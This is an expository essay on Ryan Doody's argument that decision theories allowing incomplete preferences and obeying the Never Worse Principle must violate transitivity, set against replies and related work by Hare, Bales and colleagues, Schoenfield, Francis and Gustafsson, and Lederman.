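# Ryan Doody's "Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity": choosing under risk with incomplete preferences

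## Incomplete preferences and the puzzle of the two boxes

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Ryan Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory that lets an agent leave some options unranked will violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle. Transitivity requires that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z. Under the Never Worse Principle, you should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. Violating transitivity exposes an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Doody argues that this money pump is more serious than the one that agents with unranked options already face.

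Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose, especially when the agent does not know what each choice will lead to. The standard theory assigns every outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. This method works only for an agent with complete preferences, who for any two outcomes either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In a later book chapter on the same problem, *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody notes that theorists since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 have often assumed completeness for mathematical convenience, without defending it as a requirement of rationality.

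### Gaps and indifference

Doody's running example is a choice between two all-expenses-paid holidays, a ski trip in the Alps (A) and a trip to the beach (B). Both have good things about them, and you prefer neither. Adding $20 to one of them tests whether you are indifferent. If you were, you would then prefer the trip with the money. This is what happens with a dollar bill and four quarters, where an extra penny on either side makes that side worth more, as Schoenfield (2014) observes in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*. With the holidays, you prefer the ski trip with $20 to the ski trip without it, but you do not prefer it to the beach trip. Nor do you prefer the beach trip with $20 to the ski trip.

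In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) describes such an attitude as insensitive to mild sweetening. The sweetening has to be mild because a large enough bonus might well decide between the trips. Two options that you leave unranked in this way form a preferential gap, and preferences with a gap are incomplete.

Whether a rational person can have such preferences is disputed. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think so. In their deliberately trivial example, someone torn between bowling and a picnic learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents, and remains torn. They also argue that a coherent ranking of every possible outcome would take enormous, perhaps infinite, computing power, and that rationality cannot require what finite agents cannot do. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance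 for Incomplete Preferences*, are less sure that rationality permits incomplete preferences. They point out that if it does not, the conflict in Hare's puzzle never arises.

The literature has several names for these cases, and one of them, "on a par", is ambiguous. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argued that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. They may instead be "on a par", which is a fourth relation between values. Doody sometimes uses the phrase for an attitude of the chooser, which he elsewhere calls ambivalence and which belongs with desires rather than beliefs. An ambivalent chooser may also believe that skiing and the beach are on a par in Chang's sense, but the ambivalence is not that belief.

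Gaps are a problem for the standard theory because no single utility function can represent them. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) contains a short proof, which runs as follows for a utility function *u*:

1. Let u(A) = r. You prefer neither trip to the other, so u(B) can be neither lower nor higher than r, and u(B) = r.
2. You prefer A+$20 to A, so u(A+$20) > r.
3. You do not prefer A+$20 to B, so u(A+$20) cannot be higher than u(B), which is r. This contradicts line 2.

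Without a utility function there is no expected utility to maximise, and the standard theory gives no advice.

### Hare's boxes

Hare's puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, combines a gap in preferences with uncertainty. In his original version, a coin toss puts item A in one of two opaque boxes and item B in the other, and the chooser then sees a dollar go into the right-hand box. Doody retells it with the holidays. If a fair coin landed heads, the ski voucher went into the Larger box and the beach voucher into the Regular box; if it landed tails, the vouchers went the other way round. The Larger box also contains $20. You know all this except how the coin landed.

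| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | A+$20 | B+$20 |
| Regular box | B | A |

Clearly you may take the Larger box. What philosophers dispute is whether you must.

One way to decide is to compare the boxes' prospects. An option's prospect is its probability distribution over outcomes, ignoring which state of the world yields which outcome. The Larger box gives an even chance of A+$20 and B+$20, and the Regular box gives an even chance of A and B. The Larger box's prospect is therefore the same as the Regular box's, but with $20 added to each holiday.

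Hare developed this idea into a general rule, Prospectism, which uses completions of your preferences. A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference you have and fills in the gaps coherently. It might rank skiing well above the beach, well below it, close to it or level with it. Each completion has its own utility function, which gives every option an expected utility. Under Prospectism, you should prefer one option to another if its expected utility is higher on every completion, and you lack a preference if the comparison varies between completions. Bales and colleagues state the rule in terms of choice: an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion. For example, if you could choose directly among A, A+$20 and B, you could take A+$20 or B but not A, because no completion ranks A highest. Both formulations give the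 same answer for the two boxes.

Take any completion and its utility function *u*. Let *r* be the amount the $20 adds to the utility of the ski trip, and *s* the amount it adds to the utility of the beach trip. Both are positive, because every completion keeps your preference for the extra money.

EU(Larger) = ½[u(A) + r] + ½[u(B) + s]

EU(Regular) = ½u(B) + ½u(A)

EU(Larger) − EU(Regular) = ½(r + s) > 0

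The next table works this out for two opposite completions, with invented utilities.

| | Completion that favours skiing | Completion that favours the beach |
|---|---|---|
| u(A) | 100 | 30 |
| u(A+$20) | 101 | 32 |
| u(B) | 60 | 90 |
| u(B+$20) | 61 | 93 |
| EU(Larger) | 81 | 62.5 |
| EU(Regular) | 80 | 60 |

The two completions assign very different utilities to the holidays, but each box gives an even chance of each holiday, so those utilities cancel and the boxes' expected utilities differ only because of the money. Since this holds for every completion, Prospectism requires you to take the Larger box.

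The cancellation depends on the even odds. Bales and colleagues consider a variant in which a die decides where the items go. Suppose the ski voucher is in the Larger box if the die landed on six and in the Regular box otherwise. On the completion that favours skiing, the Larger box has an expected utility of about 68 and the Regular box about 93. On the completion that favours the beach, the figures are about 83 and 40. The two completions rank the boxes differently, so Prospectism permits either box.

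Stochastic dominance also gives Prospectism's verdict in the original case, without using utilities. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends applying it even where some outcomes are not comparable. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Both boxes give a 50% chance of something at least as good as A. The chance of something at least as good as A+$20 is 50% with the Larger box and zero with the Regular box. The same holds for B and B+$20, so the Larger box stochastically dominates the Regular box.

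### The Never Worse Principle

The case that you may take the Regular box rests on comparing the boxes one state at a time. If the coin landed heads, the Larger box holds the ski trip with $20 and the Regular box holds the beach trip, and you do not prefer the ski trip with $20 to the beach trip. If it landed tails, the Larger box holds the beach trip with $20 and the Regular box holds the ski trip, and again you do not prefer what is in the Larger box. So you know before you choose that, however the coin landed, you do not prefer what is in the Larger box to what is in the Regular box.

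In Doody's terms, the Regular box is never worse than the Larger box, meaning that there is no state in which you prefer the Larger box's outcome. Unlike ordinary dominance, this relation can hold in both directions. The Larger box is also never worse than the Regular box, since you do not prefer the beach trip to the ski trip with $20, or the ski trip to the beach trip with $20. The principle therefore implies only that you are not required to favour the Larger box, and gives you no reason to favour the Regular one.

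Doody gives a stronger and a weaker version of the principle. In the 2019 paper, he holds that if one option never does worse than another, you should not disprefer it, so it would be a mistake to prefer the Larger box. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, he holds only that you are not required to disprefer such an option, so you may prefer the Larger box but don't have to. Both versions conflict with Prospectism, which requires you to prefer the Larger box.

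Bales and colleagues propose a closely related principle, Competitiveness. They call an action competitive if, however the world turns out, its consequences are not worse than those of any alternative. Competitiveness makes every competitive action permissible, so it permits taking either box. They arrived at it by weakening the dominance principle, replacing "at least as good" with "not worse". They also describe a stronger principle, Strong Competitiveness, which requires you to choose a competitive action whenever one is available. Suppose one option gives you the ski trip with $20 however a coin lands, and another gives you the plain ski trip on heads and the beach trip on tails. Ordinary dominance doesn't settle the choice, because the outcomes on tails are unranked. Strong Competitiveness requires the ski trip with $20. Bales and colleagues find that result intuitive, but they use only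 the weaker principle in their argument against Prospectism.

Schoenfield's principle, LINK, concerns value rather than preference, and she restricts it to choices in which only value matters. If you are rationally certain that one of two options will bring about more value, you must choose it. If you are rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose either. In her example, a donor must deliver cash to a meals programme or a school arts programme, whose values are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, and the donor cannot remember which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would be glad of a lift. Like the $20, the lift gives one option, driving east, the higher expected value on every way of assigning numbers to the values, but LINK still permits the donor to drive west.

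The most recent version is Statewise Maximality, which Francis and Gustafsson formulate to argue against it. Under this principle, if rationality allows you to have preferences on which you do not prefer gamble A's outcome to gamble B's in any state, it also allows you not to prefer A to B. This is close to the weaker form of Doody's principle, since it allows you to prefer the Larger box. Hare developed a second theory, deferentialism, on which you may take either box, before he cautiously sided with Prospectism.

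### Four principles that cannot all hold

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody turns the puzzle into an impossibility result. No decision theory that allows for gaps can satisfy all of these principles:

- **Neutrality:** if two options give every outcome the same probability, you are required to be indifferent between them.
- **Strict Dominance:** if you prefer one option's outcome to another's in every state, you are required to prefer that option.
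- **Sensitivity to Sweetening:** if two options leave you indifferent, then anything you prefer to the first you should also prefer to the second.
- **Never Worse** (the weaker form): if an option is never worse than its rival, you are not required to disprefer it.

Sensitivity to Sweetening applies only to indifference. The same claim about gaps would be false. In the holiday example, you prefer A+$20 to A and there is a gap between A and B, but you do not prefer A+$20 to B.

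To prove the result, Doody adds the Larger box as it was before anyone put money in it.

| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | A+$20 | B+$20 |
| Larger box without $20 | A | B |
| Regular box | B | A |

The Larger box without the $20 and the Regular box each give an even chance of A and B, so Neutrality requires you to be indifferent between them. The Larger box with the $20 is better than the Larger box without it whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Strict Dominance requires you to prefer it. Sensitivity to Sweetening then requires you to prefer the Larger box with the $20 to the Regular box. But the Regular box is never worse than the Larger box with the $20, so the Never Worse Principle implies that you are not required to have that preference.

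Doody regards this result as "of only limited interest", because nobody who finds the Never Worse Principle attractive has much reason to accept Neutrality. Neutrality is plausible if states matter only through the outcomes they produce and the probabilities of those outcomes. Defenders of the Never Worse Principle think it also matters which outcomes occur together in the same state, because that determines what you can know about how your options actually compare. Before the $20 is added, you know that one box holds a ski trip and the other a beach trip, and that you are ambivalent between those prizes whichever box each is in. On this view you should therefore be ambivalent, rather than indifferent, between the boxes. Sensitivity to Sweetening then doesn't apply, so adding $20 to one box need not make you prefer it. Neutrality rules out this ambivalence. To challenge defenders of the Never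 Worse Principle, an argument has to derive a preference for the Larger box from premises they have less reason to reject.

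## Why the Never Worse Principle breaks transitivity

Doody meets this challenge by breaking the choice between the boxes into simpler choices, none of which requires comparing a ski trip with a beach trip. *Hard Choices Made Harder* lays out the steps and refers readers to the 2019 paper for more detail.

### Two buttons

Someone has tossed a fair coin, and you don't know how it landed. Button A sets whether you win the ski trip on heads or on tails, and button B does the same for the beach trip.

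| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Push "A" | A | nothing |
| Don't push "A" | nothing | A |
| Push "B" | nothing | B |
| Don't push "B" | B | nothing |

If you had only button "A", you would have an even chance of the ski trip whether or not you pushed it. The beach trip isn't involved, so your inability to rank the two trips doesn't matter, and it seems you should be indifferent between pushing and not pushing. The same is true of button "B" on its own.

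Now suppose you have both buttons. Three of your four options matter for the argument.

| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Push neither | B | A |
| Push only "A" | A and B | nothing |
| Push both | A | B |

If you push neither button, you get a beach trip if the coin landed heads and a ski trip if it landed tails. Pushing "A" adds a ski trip on heads, but on tails it takes the ski trip away and leaves you with nothing. If a ski trip is worth as much to you alongside a beach trip as on its own, the possible gain equals the possible loss. They are equally likely, so you should be indifferent between pushing neither button and pushing only "A". Pushing "B" as well takes away the beach trip on heads, leaving the ski trip, and adds a beach trip on tails, where you would have had nothing. The gain and the loss balance again, so you should be indifferent between pushing only "A" and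 pushing both. If indifference is transitive, you should be indifferent between pushing neither button and pushing both.

Pushing both gives you what the Larger box held before anyone added money, and pushing neither gives you what is in the Regular box. If pushing both also gives you $20, Strict Dominance and Sensitivity to Sweetening together imply that you must prefer it to pushing neither. But even the weaker Never Worse Principle implies that you are not required to have this preference.

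Every step of this argument compares what two options yield in the same state, so opponents of Neutrality can't object that it ignores which outcomes occur together.

Doody calls the principle behind these steps Orthogonal Equipoise. It applies only when no state contains a gap between the two options' outcomes. For each option, you take the amount by which it is better in each state where it is better, weight that amount by the state's probability, and add up the results. If the two totals are equal, you should be indifferent between the options.

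Doody illustrates the principle with an unopened Regular box, to which you can add either a dollar or a ticket in a prize draw. Suppose the ticket has a one in a thousand chance of paying $1,000, and you value money in proportion to its amount. The dollar is better by $1 if the ticket loses, and the ticket is better by $999 if it wins. Multiplied by its probability, each advantage is 99.9 cents. You don't know which holiday is in the box, but you will get the same one either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

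### The same failure with strict preferences

The argument so far relies on the transitivity of indifference and on a principle that mixes indifference with preference, but Doody's claim in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* concerns strict preference. The following reconstruction uses the same buttons to produce a failure of transitivity among strict preferences.

| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
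|---|---|---|
| X: push both, plus $20 | A+$20 | B+$20 |
| Y: push only "A", plus $10 | A and B, plus $10 | $10 |
| Z: push neither | B | A |

Any completion of your preferences assigns a dollar value *a* to the ski trip and *b* to the beach trip, both far more than $20. We also assume that you value money in proportion to its amount and independently of the trips. The next table shows how much better one option is than another in each state, with a minus sign where it is worse.

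| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | $10 − *b* | $10 + *b* | $10 |
| Y over Z | $10 + *a* | $10 − *a* | $10 |
| X over Z | $20 + *a* − *b* | $20 + *b* − *a* | $20 |

X beats Y by an average of $10, and Y beats Z by the same amount. There is no gap in either comparison, because whichever option does better in a given state does so on every completion. So you should prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and Transitivity requires you to prefer X to Z. But X and Z differ in each state by *a* − *b* or *b* − *a*, and the ski trip is worth more on some completions while the beach trip is worth more on others. So there is a gap between X and Z on both heads and tails, and the Never Worse Principle applies.

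Each entry in the bottom row is the sum of the two entries above it. The choice between X and Y depends on how the beach trip compares with nothing, and the choice between Y and Z depends on how the ski trip compares with nothing. You can make both comparisons separately, but combining them requires you to compare the trips with each other.

The preferences for X over Y and for Y over Z rest on a natural extension of Orthogonal Equipoise: if no state contains a gap, you should prefer the option with the larger average advantage. Someone who doubts the extension can get the same preferences from the original principle. Pushing both with $10 exactly balances Y, and X is $10 better than that option in every state.

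In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Doing your best (while making do with less)*, Doody (2016) had defended a similar rule, that your preferences should follow your best estimates of how your options' actual values compare. An option's actual value is the value you assign to the outcome it would in fact produce. Under this rule, you should prefer option A to option B just when your best estimate of how far A's actual value exceeds B's is greater than your best estimate of how far B's exceeds A's. He developed this idea into Actual Value Decision Theory, a theory for agents with incomplete preferences.

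Doody then considers an objection to that theory called the Agglomeration Argument, presumably an early form of the two-button argument, which combines two separate choices into one. He concludes that the objection isn't fatal, but shows that rational agents may sometimes have instrumental preferences (preferences between options as ways of getting outcomes) that are non-transitive, though not cyclic. In the example of X, Y and Z, your preferences between the outcomes themselves can be transitive.

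### What the two versions of the principle imply

On the stronger version of the Never Worse Principle, you should not prefer X to Z. Since you should prefer X to Y and Y to Z, rationality requires you to violate Transitivity. On the weaker version, you may prefer X to Z, and if you do, your preferences among the three options are transitive.

The weaker version still conflicts with the claim that rationality requires transitive preferences. If rationality required you to prefer X to Y, to prefer Y to Z and to have transitive preferences, it would also require you to prefer X to Z. Under the weaker version, it doesn't require that, so you may have transitive preferences but don't have to. This is enough for Doody's conclusion in the thesis that intransitive preferences are sometimes permissible.

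Neither version produces a cycle, because a cycle would also require you to prefer Z to X, and nothing in the argument supports that preference. Neither X nor Z is ever worse than the other, so the stronger version forbids a preference in either direction.

A more demanding principle does produce cycles. Francis and Gustafsson consider the rule that you must prefer an option if it is never worse than the alternative and better in at least one state. They apply it to three gambles in which A+ is a slightly improved A, and B is unranked against both.

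| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, and there are gaps between them in the other two states, so the rule requires you to prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, you must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1. The Never Worse Principle doesn't have this result, because it never requires a preference. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody rejects Strong Competitiveness because it requires cyclic choices in cases of this kind. He accepts a principle that only permits you to take an option that is never worse than the others and sometimes better. Under that principle, you may go round the cycle, but you may also keep the gamble you have.

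The same paper contains another example of intransitivity without a cycle. Doody considers a compromise view that requires you to take the Larger box in Hare's puzzle, but permits you to take an option that is never worse if you also have some reason to take it. Suppose someone sweetens the Regular box with either a dollar or a ticket that has a tiny chance of winning a million, and you like the dollar more than the ticket. On this view, you should prefer the Larger box to the Regular box with the dollar, and the Regular box with the dollar to the Regular box with the ticket. But you should not prefer the Larger box to the Regular box with the ticket, because the chance of winning gives you a reason to take the Regular box. Doody observes that replacing the dollar with something you like less seems to have made the Regular box better.

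Some theories satisfy both the Never Worse Principle and Transitivity, such as the theory that you prefer an option only if it does better than its rival in every state. But that theory doesn't settle whether you should stake $1 on a coin toss that pays $100, because you do worse if you lose. Doody's claim is about plausible theories, which presumably have to let a large gain in one state outweigh a small loss in another, at least when no state contains a gap.

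### Testing the premises

The two-button argument assumes that the value of each prize doesn't depend on whether you also get the other, which may not hold for holidays. Suppose the ski trip is worth 100 to you and the beach trip 60, but both together are worth only 120, because you would be tired of travelling. Pushing only "A" then gains you 60 on heads and loses you 100 on tails, so you should prefer to push neither. Doody's answer is to choose other prizes. This is fair, because the Never Worse Principle is meant to hold for every pair of options, so one suitable pair is enough to break transitivity. Grants to two unrelated charities would work if you could not rank them, since each grant can do the same good whether or not the other is made.

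Another assumption is that you can measure how much better one outcome is than another, even though no single utility function represents your preferences. Doody makes sense of this by using the set of utility functions that represent the completions of your preferences, and he requires the weighted advantages to balance on every function in the set. They do balance in the button case, because each choice carries a possible gain of one trip and an equally likely loss of the same trip. Where no state contains a gap, this is in effect Prospectism's test for indifference. Doody acknowledges the similarity but points out that his principle is much weaker because it is restricted to such cases.

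A defender of the Never Worse Principle might reply that you can use one completion for heads and another for tails. Doody mentions a method of this kind, modelled on Hare's deferentialism, that constrains which utility functions you may choose. Without constraints, the ski trip could count for 100 on heads and 30 on tails, and the argument would fail at the first button. But removing the constraints would have serious drawbacks. You would have no settled attitude to a coin toss for a single holiday, and even a $20 bonus for pushing "A" need not make you prefer pushing it.

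To explain why a fair coin should make you indifferent, Doody assumes that you don't care how the coin lands for its own sake. If you did, winning the ski trip on heads would be a different outcome from winning it on tails. Given that assumption, opponents of Neutrality have little reason to object to the indifference about button "A" alone. With button "A", you know that one choice is actually better, though you don't know which, whereas with the boxes you know there is a gap between the actual contents.

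Attitudes to risk are a bigger problem when both buttons are present. Pushing neither guarantees you one holiday, while pushing only "A" gives you both or none. A cautious person might prefer the guarantee even if each holiday would add the same value with or without the other. Doody says later in the chapter that he has been assuming you are neutral about risk. The argument requires only that a rational person could be risk-neutral, not that everyone is. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, defends a similar assumption on the ground that rationality clearly permits an agent to value goods linearly and to be neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking.

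### A route through a third outcome

Francis and Gustafsson reach the same verdict on Hare's puzzle without combining prizes or measuring how much better one is than another. They call you coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if you don't mind which of them goes with which of two equally likely states. Neutrality would make you coin-flip indifferent between any two outcomes. They argue for it in Hare's case from three premises:

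- **Transitivity:** if you like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, you like X at least as much as Z.
- **The Sure-Thing Principle:** if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, you should compare them as you would if you knew that none of those states obtained.
- **Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference:** if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect you care about, you are coin-flip indifferent between them.

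Suppose you have a gap between eating an apple and an orange. Eating poison is worse than either in every respect you care about, so you are coin-flip indifferent between the poison and each fruit. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
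| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give you the orange in state 2, so you can ignore that state. In the other two they swap the apple and the poison, so you are indifferent.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both give you the apple in state 3. In the other two states they swap the orange and the poison, so you are indifferent.
3. Gambles 3 and 4 both give you the orange in state 1. In the other two states they swap the apple and the poison, so you are indifferent.
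4. By Transitivity, you are indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give you the poison in state 3, so by the Sure-Thing Principle you are still indifferent when you set that state aside. What remains is an even gamble on the apple and the orange, with the states swapped.

You are therefore coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange. The reasoning works for any two equally likely states, as long as there is a third possible state. As with the buttons, if both outcomes of one gamble on the apple and the orange are sweetened, you must prefer it to the unsweetened gamble with the states swapped. Again, no single step compares the two prizes you can't rank.

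Someone might object that Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference is so close to Stochastic Dominance that the argument assumes most of what it sets out to prove. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the doubts about Stochastic Dominance arise only where there are gaps in preferences, and their premise applies only where there are none. Rejecting it would mean giving up reasoning from probabilities almost entirely. They add that a failure for one pair of outcomes would lead to failures for others. For example, if you were coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison but not between an apple and an orange, you could not be coin-flip indifferent between poison and an orange either.

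Doody also considers a worry about using poison as a common reference point. If you can say how much better than poison the apple is, and how much better the orange is, it may seem that you can rank the apple and the orange. Doody answers that these differences need not lie on a single scale, and must not if incomplete preferences are rational.

A defender of both the Never Worse Principle and Transitivity has most reason to question the Sure-Thing Principle. Lederman's work on a close relative, Independence, suggests what giving up the Sure-Thing Principle might involve. Under Independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how you rank them. Lederman shows that Independence can conflict with a principle he calls Negative Dominance: you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some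 possible outcome of the second. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) point out in *Share the Sugar* that anyone who accepts a statewise principle like Doody's must also accept Negative Dominance.

Lederman's example is a consumer who values apples and oranges linearly but has no preference about some trades of one for the other. The derivation runs as follows, with four pieces of fruit as the stake:

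1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to her as no change, and the same goes for oranges. By Independence, so is an equal chance of all four results.
2. Improve the two losing results by adding four oranges to the loss of apples and four apples to the loss of oranges. She prefers the improved lottery to no change.
3. In two of the four results she now gains four oranges and either loses four apples or keeps the apples she has. On average, that is four oranges gained and two apples lost. The other two results average four apples gained and two oranges lost.
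4. By Independence, she can replace each pair with its average. So she prefers an even chance of the two averages to no change.

But these are trades on which she has no preference, so she prefers neither possible result to what she already has.

Lederman responds by keeping Transitivity and Negative Dominance and restricting Independence to lotteries whose outcomes are all comparable with one another. A similar restriction on the Sure-Thing Principle would block the first step of the coin-flip argument, because gambles 1 and 2 include both an apple and an orange. But his theory doesn't let you keep the Never Worse Principle, because it retains Stochastic Dominance and so requires you to prefer the Larger box. He acknowledges that these failures of Independence need a new justification. People usually defend violations of Independence by appealing to the security of a guaranteed minimum,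 and he doesn't see how that could justify these.

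## Which principle should give way

Doody shows that the Never Worse Principle and Transitivity conflict, but his argument doesn't settle which to give up. Someone could also escape the conflict by denying that rational people can have gaps in their preferences. Since Transitivity has a lot of independent support, much depends on how strong the case for the Never Worse Principle is.

### The likeness to dominance

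Bales and colleagues defend Competitiveness mainly by comparing it to weak dominance, the principle that you should take an option that is at least as good as its rivals in every state and better in some. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody argues that the analogy is hasty. He starts from the principle, which he regards as surely correct, that you may take an option that is at least as good as every rival in every state. If no rival matches it in every state, it weakly dominates them all and you ought to take it. If some rival matches it, you are indifferent between their outcomes in each state. The two options then don't differ in any way that matters to rational choice, so you may take either.

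This reasoning breaks down if you replace "at least as good" with "not worse". In every state, neither of Hare's boxes is worse than the other, but only because there is a gap between their contents. A gap isn't indifference, so the boxes may still differ in a way that matters, and their prospects are an obvious candidate. The Never Worse Principle is equivalent to ordinary dominance when preferences are complete, which may be why it looks just as secure.

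### Deferring to a better-informed self

Hare considered a different argument that you may take either box. If you looked inside, you would have no preference between the boxes and would think it permissible to take either. Surely you may defer to a version of yourself who has the same preferences but knows more.

Francis and Gustafsson reply with a case they call Chancy Sugar, in which A+ is a slightly improved A.

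| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on heads | A+ | A |
| Sugar on tails | A | A+ |

You know that once you find out how the coin landed, you will not be indifferent between these gambles. But you should be indifferent now, so you can't always adopt the attitudes of your better-informed self.

Francis and Gustafsson also reject the proposal that you should defer only about attitudes that settle what to choose. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a correct guess wins $1 while a wrong one costs $10. Your better-informed self would certainly prefer the winning bet to not betting, but not betting is still the sensible choice. The argument from deference therefore needs an explanation of why you may defer about a lack of preference in particular.

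### What decision theory is for

Schoenfield's defence of LINK could supply that explanation. She argues that we want valuable outcomes and care about expected value only as a guide when we don't know which option will bring more value. If you are certain that neither option will bring more value than the other, a theory that still requires you to choose a particular one requires something you don't care about. She says such a theory has an "expected-value fetish" and compares it to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale to a patient who knows that neither is healthier.

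Doody is sympathetic, but he disputes her claim that the standard theory always satisfies LINK. His counterexample is evidential decision theory, which weights each outcome by how likely it is given that you choose the option. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. You know that taking both boxes will get you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the predictor did. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks this theory is wrong, but it has serious defenders, so LINK expresses one conception of rationality among several, and prospectists can say that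 they hold another.

Francis and Gustafsson accept that decision theory should help you satisfy your preferences over final outcomes. They disagree about how to count a state in which there is a gap. If such a state counts as neutral, you would have to prefer any option that is sometimes better and never worse. That rule produces the cycle among three gambles described earlier.

They propose instead that any reason to favour a gamble must come from the reasons to favour its outcomes. Suppose you have no preference between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling.

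| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the raise | lawyer | poet |
| With the raise | poet + $1 | lawyer + $1 |

The gamble with the raise gives more fulfilment on heads, and the other gamble gives more on tails, by the same amount. If lawyers earn $50,000 more than poets, the gamble without the raise pays $49,999 more on heads, and the gamble with it pays $50,001 more on tails. The differences in fulfilment cancel out and the gamble with the raise pays more on balance, so you should prefer it.

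The two sides combine the same considerations in different orders. Francis and Gustafsson first add up each consideration across the states, which removes the conflict between pay and fulfilment before they combine the two. A defender of the Never Worse Principle first compares whole outcomes within each state, where pay and fulfilment do conflict. That order has its own rationale, because you will end up in one of those states, not in an average of them.

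### The reason to take the money

Hare's main argument for taking the Larger box is that the extra money gives you a reason to take it, and you have no reason to take the Regular box instead. Doody illustrates this by imagining that someone asks you afterwards to explain your choice. You can't explain taking the Regular box by saying it might have contained the ski trip, because the same was true of the Larger box. Nor can you say you knew its contents wouldn't be worse, since you knew that about the Larger box too.

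Schoenfield questions how this argument counts reasons. In her charity example, you could give as your reason for driving west that it helps whichever programme has its office there, and that is not a reason to drive east. She also points out that reasons don't simply add up, because gaining one reason for an action can weaken the others.

Bales and colleagues support the point about adding with their own example. After a fire destroys your possessions, a charity offers you a choice between two boxes. One holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decided which went where. The charity also added a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes.

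| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | casual voucher, $1 |
| Left-hand box | casual voucher, suit | suit-shop voucher |

You can't rank the two vouchers on their own, but you would much rather have the casual voucher with a suit than anything else on offer, because then you could dress for both home and work. So you should take the left-hand box. But the chances of getting each voucher and the suit, considered separately, are the same for both boxes, and only the right-hand box adds a dollar, so Hare's reasoning would forbid taking the left-hand box. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons must concern whole outcomes rather than their parts.

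This is a good objection to the argument about reasons, but it doesn't apply to Prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes and also recommends the left-hand box. A defender of Hare could add that the suit is worth more with one voucher than with the other, whereas the $20 in the holiday case is worth the same with either trip.

Stochastic dominance supports the Larger box without counting reasons. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, Bader questions whether it matters that two outcomes occur in the same state. State-by-state reasoning fails when your choice affects the probabilities of the states. For example, someone who hears an air-raid siren might reason that they will either die or survive, and that either way they would rather avoid an uncomfortable shelter. This ignores that sheltering makes death less likely. Dominance principles therefore apply only where the probabilities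 don't depend on the choice. Bader suggests that these principles may then rely only on the outcomes being equally probable, not on their occurring in the same state, in which case it shouldn't matter which holiday goes with heads.

### Pay or Roll

Doody grants that Hare's argument about reasons might justify Prospectism's verdict on the original boxes. Perhaps you may take an option that is never worse only if you also have some reason to take it. He then changes the case so that you do have a reason. *Hard Choices Made Harder* gives you a choice between paying $2.50 for the Larger box with its $20 and leaving the outcome to a fair die. You get the Regular box if the die landed on 1, and the Larger box free otherwise.

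| | Heads, die on 1 (1/12) | Heads, die on 2–6 (5/12) | Tails, die on 1 (1/12) | Tails, die on 2–6 (5/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A+$17.50 | A+$17.50 | B+$17.50 | B+$17.50 |
| Roll | B | A+$20 | A | B+$20 |

Both options give an even chance of each holiday. Paying leaves you with $17.50 for certain, while rolling gives you a 5/6 chance of $20, which is worth $16.67 on average. If you are neutral about risk and value money in proportion to its amount, independently of the holidays, Prospectism requires you to pay.

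But if the die landed on anything from 2 to 6, rolling gets you the same holiday and $2.50 more. If it landed on 1, rolling gets you the other holiday without the money, and there is a gap between the outcomes. So rolling is never worse than paying and has a 5/6 chance of being better. Doody's Principle of Predominance, which lets you take an option that is never worse than its rivals and sometimes better, therefore permits you to roll.

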